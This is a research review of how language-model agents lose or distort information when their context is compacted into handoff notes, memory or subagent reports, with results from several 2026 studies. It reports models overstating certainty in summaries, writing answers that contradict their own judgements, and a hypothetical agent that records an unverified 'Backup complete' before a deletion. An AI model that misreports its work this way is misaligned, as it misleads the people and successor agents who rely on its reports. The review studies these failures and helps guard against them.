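# How language-model agents detect errors in inherited context and check their own work

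## How an agent comes to depend on text it has not checked

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. People use agents to repair code, find obscure facts on the web and write research reviews, and some of these jobs run for hours. During such long jobs, an agent cannot keep everything it has read in its context. It eventually continues from a summary, a stored note or another agent's report, and then relies on statements whose evidence it can no longer see. Researchers study whether the agent notices when such a statement is wrong, and what the agent does next.

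### The loop and the window

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent more briefly as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop".

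The model keeps no private notebook between queries. Codex sends the whole conversation afresh each time, so the prompt grows with every step. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write this down formally. Let I stand for the task instructions, a for the model's response at a step and o for the tool output that follows. Before step t the model works from the context

hₜ = (I, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

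As long as the full record of instructions, actions and tool results fits in the context, the agent can reread any part of it. At step 90, for example, it can still check whether a test passed at step 12.

An agent's context can outgrow the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) allowed in one query, counting input and output together. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a worked guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes a test in which an agent was asked to compare eight synthetic review articles on organisms used in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. By the fifth query, the context held 335,279 tokens, of which file contents made up 96.3% and the agent's own reasoning 1.7%. The model had a million-token window and finished the task. With a 200,000-token window, the fourth query would have failed and the task would have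 stopped halfway.

A larger context window delays the problem but does not remove it. Accuracy falls as the context lengthens, even when every relevant fact is still present, which engineers call context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites drops of between 13.9% and 85% from earlier experiments. Anthropic attributes the effect partly to the models' architecture, in which n tokens form n² pairwise relationships, and partly to training data that contains more short texts than long ones. Because the decline is gradual, there is no obvious point at which to cut the context, and developers' choices vary widely. The agent framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cuts at 90% of the window by default. Anthropic's default is 150,000 tokens, according to He, but *Slipstream* reports that the company recommends cutting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for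 some workloads. At those lower settings, an agent may lose access to its own earlier work many times in one task.

### One compaction, step by step

The usual way to shorten the context is compaction, in which the program replaces most of the record with a summary and the agent continues from there. Jiang and colleagues published the full text of their compaction procedure. They ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on web research and software repair, with a working limit of 32,000 tokens and at most three compactions per task.

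When the context reaches a set length, the program interrupts the work, regardless of what the agent is doing, and appends an instruction. Jiang and colleagues use this instruction to ask the model for a concise handoff summary for another agent that will resume the task. The summary should cover progress and key decisions, constraints and observations, the next steps, and any data the next agent will need. The model may not call tools during this turn, so if the context doesn't show whether a file was saved, the model cannot check.

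The program then builds the new context. It keeps the task instructions, the summary m and the last k exchanges between model and tools:

h̃ₜ = (I, m, aₜ₋ₖ, oₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

Jiang and colleagues set k to 1, so the program keeps a single exchange word for word and drops everything else, including any earlier summary. After a second compaction, a fact from before the first one remains only if the model copied it into both summaries.

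In this report, the summary is called the handoff note, and the agent that continues from it is called the successor. The successor first sees the user's original task. Next is a message explaining that another agent started on the problem and left a summary, with the advice to "build on the work that has already been done and avoid duplicating work". The handoff note and the one surviving exchange follow. The "other agent" was the same model a moment earlier. The advice is a sensible way to save tokens, but it also discourages checking, because rerunning a test to confirm that it passed would ordinarily count as duplicated work.

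Compaction can replace an agent's entire context with a much shorter summary. In a rerun of the ageing-research task with a compaction trigger of 180,000 tokens, compaction occurred just after the agent had opened the second four articles and before it had taken any notes on them. A summary of 2,783 tokens replaced everything so far. From then until its final answer, the agent's context never exceeded 5,829 tokens, about a seventh of the length of one article. The agent ran two keyword searches and wrote its comparison of eight organisms without reopening any of the articles.

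Commercial systems differ in what they carry over. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a scheme in which the server drops every message before the summary. Its *Compaction overview* describes options that let a developer also keep recent turns word for word or supply a different summariser. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carries over the five files it accessed most recently. The first version of Codex produced a summary that a person could read, but Bolin reports that it now uses an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. In OpenAI's example for developers, the output consists of the user's message and one such item. Because the item is encrypted, nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with the original conversation.

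A bad summary sets off no alarm. Chen and colleagues point out that whoever writes it must predict what the agent will need later, and that once the summary has replaced the history, every later step follows from the summary. The agent's behaviour therefore looks coherent whether or not the summary is right. Jiang and colleagues measure the damage as the distance between what the model would do from the short context and what it would do from the full one:

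D_KL(π(· | h̃ₜ) ‖ π(· | hₜ)),

where π is the model's probability distribution over its next output and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. They can compute this because they keep both contexts during training. A successor in the middle of a task has only the short one.

### Memory, subagents and takeover

Compaction is one of four sources of inherited context, the part of the context that reports earlier work the agent cannot see.

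Many agents keep a memory between sessions by writing notes to files outside the context and reading them back later, perhaps after days. Anthropic describes an agent playing Pokémon that kept tallies over thousands of steps, such as how many levels a creature had gained on a given route, and resumed from its notes after each reset. The agent that did the work does not always write the memory itself. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, compared three agent systems and found that all three condense session content into lasting memory through subagents, background processes or dedicated routines. Gu's own system, CheetahClaws, stores a confidence value and a measure of recency with each entry. The other two, Claude Code and OpenClaw, infer how far to trust an entry from how the system has accessed it. This is a weak guide, because an agent can consult a false note often.

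The second source is a subagent's report. A lead agent gives part of the job to a subagent with a fresh context, which may read tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent never had the full record of that work. Gu calls this danger "confident-but-unchecked", meaning that the output is plausible but no later part of the system validates it.

Finally, an agent may take over a task that another left unfinished because the first ran out of time or the user switched models. What the successor first sees in Jiang and colleagues' procedure would need almost no change to fit this case, since the message already mentions another agent. The successor can usually inspect the files that the first agent edited. These files show what the first agent did but rarely why, so the successor depends on the note for the reasons, the abandoned attempts and the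 user's remarks along the way.

### Five ways the text can be wrong

Omission means that the text leaves out something the successor needs. Chen and colleagues describe a real run in which an agent had to find a first name shared by two people whose mothers also shared one. It had three candidates and had partly verified Tom, the right answer, but the summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification. The successor investigated Declan and never returned to Tom. Omission is the most common kind in their data, and it is hard to catch because the note contains no false sentence to test. A summary also doesn't mark where material was left out. With tool-result clearing, a less drastic way to save space, the program deletes old tool outputs but keeps the line showing that the agent made each call, so the model can see the gap and repeat the call.

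A distortion is text that misreports something in the record. Another agent in the *Slipstream* paper had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in a second. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The successor did so, and the tests failed.

Invention adds something to the text that is not in the record. A third agent had identified an 18-inch-tall sideshow performer as Tom Thumb and still had to find a publication about him. After compaction, the text named the performer as "Jeffrey Hudson", and the agent searched for the wrong man. Chen and colleagues class this case as both omission and fabrication, since the right name also disappeared, and real errors will often fit more than one category.

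A stale statement was true when someone wrote it, but a later change has made it false. Gu's example is a memory entry that gives `utils/loader.py` as the file that defines the data loader. After a programmer reorganises the code, the entry is wrong, but a search through memory will still rank it highly. The entry also still matches the old record, so only checking it against the current files can reveal the error.

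The last kind is a change of status, where a guess, a plan or an action in progress is later presented as an established fact. It is listed separately from distortion, though it could be counted there, because every name and number in the sentence may be right while the error is in a verb or a dropped "probably". The summary in He's run avoided this error where it would have been easy to make. It marked the second batch "FILES HAVE BEEN READ, NOTE NOT YET RECORDED". If it had called the batch done, the successor would have had no reason to record the note.

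As an example of the last kind, suppose that an agent has to migrate a company's customer database to a new server and then delete the old copy. Early on, it issues the backup command, and the tool reports that the backup has started. Forty steps later, compaction runs, and the handoff note includes the line "Backup complete" and lists deleting the old database as the successor's next task. The record shows only that the backup started. It may since have finished or crashed, or it may still be running. The line could be true, but it is an unsupported claim, meaning a statement that the record does not bear out.

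### Noticing, verifying and correcting

The successor in this example can go wrong at three separate points, and experiments on agents often measure only one of them.

The agent may not notice that a statement like "Backup complete" could be false. It might doubt the statement because the note gives no finishing time or file size, or because a lot depends on it. Gu recommends that agents treat everything retrieved from memory as a hypothesis until they have checked it against the live environment.

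Verifying means getting evidence that settles the matter. The successor could read the backup tool's log, or test whether the backup file opens and holds the expected number of rows. Rereading the note, however carefully, adds no evidence. An agent can also verify without first noticing anything wrong, if its instructions require it to read the log before every deletion.

Correcting an error means fixing both the false claim and whatever depends on it. If the log shows that the backup crashed, the successor has to rerun the backup, wait for it to finish and correct the note, or the next successor will inherit the same false claim. It may also have to undo steps it took on the assumption that the backup existed.

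An agent can succeed at one of these and still fail at the next. It can remark that the backup status looks uncertain and delete the database anyway. It can read the log, see the crash, and repair the backup, but leave "Backup complete" in the note. A researcher who records only whether the migration succeeded cannot tell these agents apart. If the backup happened to finish in time, an agent that never questioned the line gets the same score as one that checked it.

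## Writing a handoff note about work that is only half understood

The writer of the line "Backup complete" could have written something more accurate, since the record showed that the backup had only started. Often, though, the context fills up while the agent is still working something out, and the record holds clues that nobody has yet put together. A language model will still write a fluent summary, but it may leave out an observation that doesn't look important yet and would have mattered later, or it may present a hunch as a finding.

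*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) calls the second mistake "confidence laundering". An agent may be weighing several hypotheses, but the next stage of the system needs a single answer or action. The agent picks one and passes it on without its doubts, and the next stage treats it as a settled premise.

It is hard to measure how often this happens in real work, because the writer of a bad note may not have understood the task or may have understood it but left out what they knew, and nobody can check which. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by building tasks small enough to have a complete answer key.

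### Small worlds with an answer key

The study uses 56 worlds, each a small program with hidden rules. An agent reads a text screen, replies with one to five short actions, and reads the resulting screen. A run, called a life, continues until the agent runs out of moves, triggers a rule that ends the game, or reaches the goal. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is. A row of five marks on the screen shows the agent's progress, and the score for a life is the highest mark reached, from 0 to 5.

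In one world the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the required dial settings, coded as off, dim, bright or blinking. Pressing one button earns the first mark and starts a timed operation. The agent completes the operation by pressing the other button, which works only once both dials match the lamps and the agent has made one further move. The life ends if three moves pass after the first button press without a correct completion. Four completions light all the marks. An agent new to this world knows none of these rules. It can only try actions, watch how the lamps respond, and infer from several failed lives what caused each result.

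Each world comes in sixteen versions that share the same rules but differ in layout, starting values and winning moves, and no two lives in a row use the same version. Replaying a winning sequence from one version on another works at most 5% of the time. A recorded route therefore rarely helps the next player, and a note is useful only as far as it describes what is true of every version. The names in the worlds are made-up words, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

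The answer key lists each world's rules as separate facts, with five to eight per world and 323 in all. Each world also has a designer's note that fits all its rules into 300 characters, or about two long sentences. Liu tried these notes on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, which reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the designer's note and 0.6% without it. So 300 characters are enough, and even a weak model can act on a good note. Writing a good note still takes some skill, since several designer's notes that contained every rule failed the test until Liu reworded them.

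### One agent against a chain of eight

In the main experiment, eight agents form a chain and play one life each. Each agent receives a note of at most 300 characters from the one before, then writes a new one based on that note and what it saw in its own life. For comparison, a single agent plays all eight lives in one conversation and keeps everything. The chain and the single agent meet the same versions in the same order.

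The table gives average marks out of 5. For the chain and the single agent, the averages cover lives 5 to 8, when there had been time to learn. "Share lost" is the gap between the single agent and the chain, as a fraction of the single agent's gain over an agent with no information. The last column gives the life by which the single agent had reached the chain's eighth-life score.

| Model | No information | Chain | Single agent | Designer's note | Share lost | Equivalent life |
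|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent, and none of the 95% confidence intervals for the difference includes zero. The chains kept improving up to the last life, so the notes were passing on some useful information, but the chains learned at about half the single agent's speed. Sol's late lives in a chain reached the goal 57% of the time, against 74% for the single agent. The weaker models reached the goal so rarely in either condition that a test counting only finished tasks would hardly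 have detected their drop in performance in the chain.

How much a model lost depended on how hard it found the world. On the 13 worlds that Sol's single agent solved within two lives, the chain lost only 0.03 marks. It lost 0.62 marks on the 20 worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 on the 23 that took longer or were never solved. When a model can work a world out in one life, it only has to record the result. A model that can't learn a world at all has nothing to hand on. In worlds built like machines, where Sol's chains lost 2.23 marks, the four weaker models lost only 0.2 to 0.7 because their single agents hadn't got far either. Liu concludes that a stronger model moves the loss to harder worlds instead of removing it. The data fit that, although Astra, the strongest model, also lost the smallest share.

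### Where the loss comes from

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: a new agent plays each life, each note summarizes the past in 300 characters, and each writer sees only the previous note and one life. Liu ran two other kinds of chain to separate the effects of these differences. In one, each new agent receives the full record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, agents still play from a 300-character note, but its writer can read the full record first.

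Write M for the average score of the single agent, F for the chain that passes on the full record, C for the chain whose writers read the full record, and R for the ordinary chain. Then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

M − F is the loss from changing the agent. F − C is the loss from compressing the record once, and C − R is the loss from compressing it repeatedly, by writing summaries from summaries. The equation holds for any four numbers, but we can interpret its terms this way because each pair of neighbouring conditions differs in only one respect.

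Three models went through all four conditions, each on the ten worlds where it had lost most. GPT-6.1 Sol scored M = 4.24, F = 4.29, C = 3.47 and R = 1.65, which gives

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82.

Repeated compression accounts for 70% of Sol's loss, 82% of Astra's (1.08 marks) and 40% of Terra's (0.81 marks). A single compression lowered scores by between 0.72 and 0.92 marks in all three models. Changing the agent had no detectable effect. Terra's fresh agents scored 0.30 marks lower than the original agent, with an interval that includes zero, and Astra's scored 0.49 marks higher. A record of screens and actions, without any of the earlier reasoning, was enough for the fresh agents.

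The 70% and 82% figures may slightly overstate the remedy's effect. Liu chose these worlds because the loss was largest there, and with only a few runs, some of them will have looked bad partly by chance. The comparison over all 56 worlds avoids this problem. In that comparison, letting the writers read the record raised Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%.

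Many agents work in the expensive way, including those that follow Jiang and colleagues' compaction procedure, where each new summary builds on the last.

### What the notes contained

An answer key also makes it possible to grade the notes themselves. Liu gave each note to a separate model with multiple-choice questions about every fact, each with an option for facts missing from the note. The answers showed whether the note had each fact right, had it wrong or left it out. Two such graders agreed on 91.1% of 1,591 judgements.

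Sol's notes had 30% of the facts right after the first life and 50% by the fifth, and then stopped improving. Astra's rose from 24% to 50%. In late notes, only 6% of the facts were wrong for Sol and 4% for Astra, while well over 40% were missing for both.

The chains usually preserved correct facts but rarely recovered missing ones. A fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time for Sol and 87% for Astra, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time for Sol and 15% for Astra. Both also repeated wrong facts more often than they corrected them. In the next note, Sol repeated 60% of wrong facts and corrected 16%, while Astra repeated 49% and corrected 20%. The remaining wrong facts presumably dropped out.

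Writers who could read the full record produced notes with more of the facts right. On the worlds graded for this comparison, Sol's late notes then had 47% of the facts right, compared with 24% for its ordinary notes. Astra's late notes had 54% right, compared with 40% for its ordinary ones.

In a different grading, a model that had the true rules split each note into claims and sorted them into true rules (which apply whichever version an agent is playing), false claims, and records of a single game. On the ten worlds where Sol lost most, true rules made up 16% of its late notes, false claims 18% and single-game records 65%. On ten worlds without loss, the shares were 44%, 8% and 48%. False claims look more common here than in the fact-by-fact grading, probably because the fact list covers only the real rules. A writer can also be wrong about other things, such as what ended the last life,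 and the chains did collect guesses of that sort.

The study only partly supports the claim that a writer who half understands a task produces subtle falsehoods. Missing rules far outnumber false ones, and a typical bad note leaves out a needed rule while giving a lot of detail about a single game. On the hardest worlds, false claims take up slightly more of the text than true rules, but we can't tell from the scores how much harm came from false claims and how much from missing rules.

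Liu attributes the gaps to notes carrying only conclusions. When a rule takes several lives to see, most agents in the chain have only scattered observations that no single agent could interpret. Each one leaves its observations out of the note without knowing that they matter, so the next agent can't compare them with its own.

### Chains of people and chains of models

Psychologists have used such chains since Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in *Remembering* (1932). One person receives some material and passes on a version of it, and the next person gets only that version, as in the game of telephone.

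Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish gave the process a mathematical form in 2007, in work on what researchers call iterated learning. Suppose that all learners share the same prior, p(h), which is how likely each rule h seems to them before they see any evidence. A learner sees data d that the previous learner produced, adopts a rule with probability p(h | d), as Bayes' theorem prescribes, and then produces new data for the next learner with probability p(d | h). If one generation's rules follow the prior, the probability that the next generation adopts a rule h′ is

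Σ_d Σ_h p(h′ | d) p(d | h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′).

When each learner in a chain learns from the one before, the chain converges on the learners' prior under mild conditions, wherever it started. After enough generations, the learners believe what they would have expected anyway, and nothing remains of the evidence the first learner saw.

An agent in the 56 worlds differs somewhat from this kind of learner because it also collects fresh evidence by playing a life. That is probably why the chains kept improving. But it gets evidence from earlier lives only through another agent's words, and Liu points out that this is the part that should fade according to the theory.

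People seem to manage better. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that the 56 worlds build on. Eighty people, in ten chains of eight, played ten unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game and then edited the inherited message for the next player, with a bonus that depended partly on how well the next player did. Players won about 1.5 more levels with each generation. In most games the chains got as far as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly the same number of lives. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, and about 80% of the editing consisted of additions. Players who did badly often left the message as it was, so the next player could recover.

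This doesn't prove that people write better notes than models. The players in a human chain all began with the same first level, so they could pass on a route through it as well as a rule. They also had two lives while the agents had one, and their messages could get longer. Nobody has yet reported how people do on the 56 worlds.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of models for 50 generations. Each model instance rephrased the text it received, continued it, or took inspiration from it to write a new one. The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted the line

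final value = I + s × initial value

to see how far the starting text still mattered at the end. If the slope s is close to zero, texts end up in much the same place wherever they began, and the chain has a strong "attractor". Looser instructions led to stronger attractors, and toxicity had a stronger one than length. The texts at the end of a chain often differed significantly from those after a single retelling, so a one-step test would have missed the drift. All four properties concern style and tone, however, and a text can keep its tone while its content becomes false.

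### Summaries that claim more than their source

The better evidence on subtle falsehood comes from a simpler situation, in which the writer has the whole source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They looked for three changes: from a statement about the people studied to one about a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation.

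One of their examples is a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial concluded that either of two weekly doses improved blood-sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were taking other drugs. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in young people with the disease. Although the summary sounds like the original, it omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and adds "safe", which the original conclusion did not mention.

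Broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B than in the original abstracts, depending on the prompt. Summaries by the three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. For 100 medical articles that experts had also summarised for a professional digest, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. These models are now old. The measure also treats any broadening as an error, though some broad statements are justified. Peters and Chin-Yee deliberately didn't judge which, because they were testing only whether a summary was faithful to its source.

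An agent that reads only abstracts may be working from overstated findings before it summarises anything. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports a small test of one model. In some fields, the model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section.

More recent models have the problem too. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and had another model judge whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. People disagree a lot about this, but the judge's ratings correlated better with the average human opinion than a typical human annotator's did (0.47 against 0.34). Depending on the model and the task, 12.5% to 75% of the rewrites changed the level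 of certainty, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models were not reliably better, and Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the findings it rewrote as news.

Belem and colleagues also ran the test as a chain, with each paraphrase rewritten in turn. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% were more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the damage occurred at the first rewrite and little afterwards. An agent that compacts its context repeatedly could follow either pattern. The researchers think it may matter that the radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words, so there were more to lose, but they haven't established this.

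Hardly any of this depends on half-understanding, because there is little to misunderstand in a single sentence. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between whether a model already believes a claim and whether it inflates that claim.

The closest thing to a handoff note in this research is the summary that one clinician leaves for another. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models write such summaries from 1,200 clinical documents. A program had marked 9,184 findings in the documents, along with the words that gave their status, such as "likely", "possible" or "no evidence of". Given a plain request, the models kept 50% to 55% of the findings. Of those, only 43% to 46% kept their original status, while 38% to 42% became definite statements and about 2% became more hedged. About a third of the marked findings were denials, so the figures mix lost doubt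 with lost negation, and a human check found that the marking was only 82% accurate. Even with these limits, the changes clearly tended toward definite statements.

One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also sorted such phrases by level of certainty in a direct test and got 78% right. So it can usually identify how certain a phrase is, even though it often loses that information when it summarises.

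Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found the same gap in current frontier systems. He asked six of them 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, which the models could not have seen in training and which he excluded from their searches. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but it said so plainly for only 8% in its ordinary answers. Those answers usually acknowledged that the question was open and then described related work as having answered most of it.

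Part of the trouble was that the models overstated what the related papers had shown. On questions built to differ substantially from published work, three of the systems wrongly described 138 cited papers as answering or nearly answering the question. When Zyskind asked them to check the papers separately, they rejected 120 of those 138 claims. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims about closer matches, so they weren't rejecting everything. Across 22 models that read identical papers, the more capable ones judged the papers better but had larger gaps between those judgements and what they wrote in their answers.

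In the 56 worlds, writers mostly left out what they hadn't worked out, whereas Zyskind's models often had the right judgement available and wrote something else, so either problem can produce a bad note.

### What helps the writer

The remedies differ for each of these problems. Liu compared several remedies for missing rules on the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol had lost most. The scores are again average marks out of 5.

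| What the writer had to do | Note limit in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a note, with no further instruction | 300 | 1.65 |
| The same | 600 | 2.48 |
| The same | 1,500 | 3.83 |
| The same | 3,000 | 3.65 |
| Revise the inherited note | 300 | 1.98 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 300 | 1.57 |
| The same | 600 | 1.95 |
| Mark what was verified and record what remains unexplained | 1,500 | 3.49 |
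| Read the full record, then write a note | 300 | 3.47 |
| The same | 1,500 | 3.47 |

At 300 characters, access to the record more than doubled the score, and allowing a longer note didn't raise it further. Without the record, the score rose greatly with length, up to about 1,500 characters. Liu thinks the longer note partly substitutes for the record because it has room for observations whose meaning isn't clear yet. For Astra and Terra, too, a short note written from the record did about as well as an ordinary note five times as long.

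None of the instructions made much difference. The gaps of a few tenths of a mark between them could easily be noise, so I wouldn't read the lower scores for the list or the verification marks as evidence of harm. The scores measure only how far the later players got. Marking what the writer had verified might still help a successor decide what to check, but the experiment didn't test that.

Instructions have a mixed record of preventing overclaiming. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. Du and colleagues got better results by telling models to keep hedged statements hedged. The share of findings that kept their original status rose to between 56% and 63%, and the share that became definite fell to between 24% and 29%. Belem and colleagues reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1% by telling models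 to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. The instruction about certainty made inflation and deflation about equally common, so there was no bias on average, but many individual sentences were still wrong.

Naming the hedges seems to work better than asking for accuracy in general, but this is only a guess because the studies used different models and measures. Their findings conflict on whether to reduce randomness in the model's output. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the least random setting and recommend it, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion there.

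Zyskind had more success with a fixed template, which he filled with each model's separate yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the cited papers. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Telling the models to state their judgement first raised the share across the six systems only from 52% to 63%, because the description of earlier work that followed still made the question sound partly answered. The template's answer is only as accurate as the judgement it prints, and the template would not help a writer in one of the 56 worlds who hasn't found the rule.

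For that writer the record is the best remedy tested, but the evidence comes from one study of small, artificial worlds, with models from two companies. Liu claims only that the parts of the loss rank in the same order for the models tested, not that the size of the loss carries over to software or other real work. GPT-5.6 Terra is a partial exception even to that order, because one compression caused as much loss as repeated compression. The code is not public, so other researchers can't yet rerun the experiment or inspect the worlds.

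The small scale matters most for the remedy Liu recommends, which is to store the record outside the working context and give it to whoever writes the next summary. The study's record covers eight lives of at most 60 moves each, on short text screens, so a model can easily read it in one go. Agents on real tasks compact their context because the record no longer fits. Storing the record elsewhere keeps the working agent's context short, but the summary writer still has to read everything, perhaps with a larger context window or in several passes, and the study tested neither. Where nobody can keep the record, Liu's second choice is a longer note.

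## What summaries lose, distort and invent

The writers in Liu's small worlds often had little to pass on because they had not discovered the rule in a single life. But an agent on an ordinary task usually has the fact it will need somewhere in the record when compaction starts, and a model has to carry that fact into the summary unchanged. Real tasks have no answer key, so researchers compare summaries with the full record, or give a successor agent different versions of a summary and watch what it does.

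### Cutting successful runs in two

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 tasks that an agent could already do reliably: 79 questions that take long web searches to answer, 96 repairs to real software, and 25 workplace jobs involving files and tools. To select them, the researchers had the agent attempt each candidate task three times and kept only those it solved every time in runs of at least eight rounds. They then took one successful run of each task and cut it off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.

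The model under test then summarises everything before the cut except the task instructions, which are passed on word for word. The summary should have a tenth as many characters as the text it replaces. A program sends it back for revision until its length is within 3% of the target or the model has had 30 tries. The original agent resumes from this summary, with its files as they stood at the cut, and may take no more actions than the successful run took after the cut. It continues three times from each summary, and the score is the share of continuations that finish the task.

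Successors working from summaries by twelve different models finished 56.7% of continuations on average. The rate was highest with Claude Opus 5's summaries, at 68.5%, and lowest with Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro's, at 46.0%. The 43-point shortfall from 100% probably overstates the harm done by compaction, because an agent that has solved a task three times can still fail the fourth time, and a budget of T − b actions is too small for a slower route than the one in the chosen run. The comparison between models is more reliable, since all twelve were tested with the same budgets.

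The position of the cut had a large effect, in opposite directions for search and software. The table gives success rates in percent. Rows with a summary are averages over all twelve models.

| Task, and what the successor had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no summary | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search, summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Software, original files, no summary | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
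| Software, edited files, no summary | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Software, edited files, summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

In a search task, almost everything the agent has learned exists only in its context. A later cut leaves more to carry over and fewer actions for finding it again. In software repair, the agent's edits are already in the files. After a cut at 75%, a successor with no account of the earlier work still finished 71.9% of the repairs. After a cut at 25%, the summary gave no benefit. Successors finished 86.9% of the time when the first agent had edited a file before the cut, compared with 53.0% when it had not.

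### What goes missing

One search question asked for the name of a yacht that a seabird attacked in February 2014. Before the cut, the agent had run seven rounds of searches, and some of the results were spam written to match the question. The agent correctly flagged the spam, but the right answer, "Seeker 1", appeared twice beside it. Nine of the twelve summaries left the name out, and the other three listed it among the spam. The successors had only three actions left, and every successor failed without searching for the name. The writers' mistake is understandable, since it is sensible to cut material that the agent has marked as junk.

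To count errors across all the tasks, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as an annotator. It first read each record without any summary and listed the items a successor would need, 27.9 on average. It then compared each summary with the list and classified 69.1% of the items as preserved, 25.3% as missing and 5.6% as distorted. Omissions were more than four times as common as distortions, and missing rules also outnumbered false ones in Liu's worlds. The researchers reviewed a subset of the labels by hand but don't report an agreement rate.

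Omissions mostly slowed the successors down. Among failed continuations, those whose summary lacked a critical fact repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often than the others. The successors often seemed to realise that something was missing. In 95.1% of the failures where the annotator could judge this, they tried to reconstruct earlier facts or progress, and many ran out of actions while doing so. These figures cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often the same omissions did no harm.

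### Why benchmark scores can stay flat

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much less damage. They set OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, to compact its context at different lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The tasks had time limits of six to ten hours and included reimplementing the methods of a machine-learning paper and rebuilding a program without its source code. The OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting and no more than about twice at the highest.

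Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, had scores that changed little between settings. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the machine-learning papers fell from about 0.60 when it compacted rarely to 0.38 at the lowest setting. Some models' scores also depended on which model wrote the summaries. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote them, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6 did about as well as it did with its own summaries. Saving the full record to a file that the agent could consult did not raise any model's score beyond the margin of error.

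The experiment is small, with three papers, two programs and two runs per setting, so it could easily miss a modest effect. Still, the result fits the software rows in the table above, and Salle and colleagues explain it in much the same way. The goal of these tasks never changes, and the agent can reread its progress on disk. The time limits probably matter too. An agent with ten hours can redo an hour's work and still get the same score, whereas CompAct-Bench caps the number of actions, so repeating work soon makes the agent fail.

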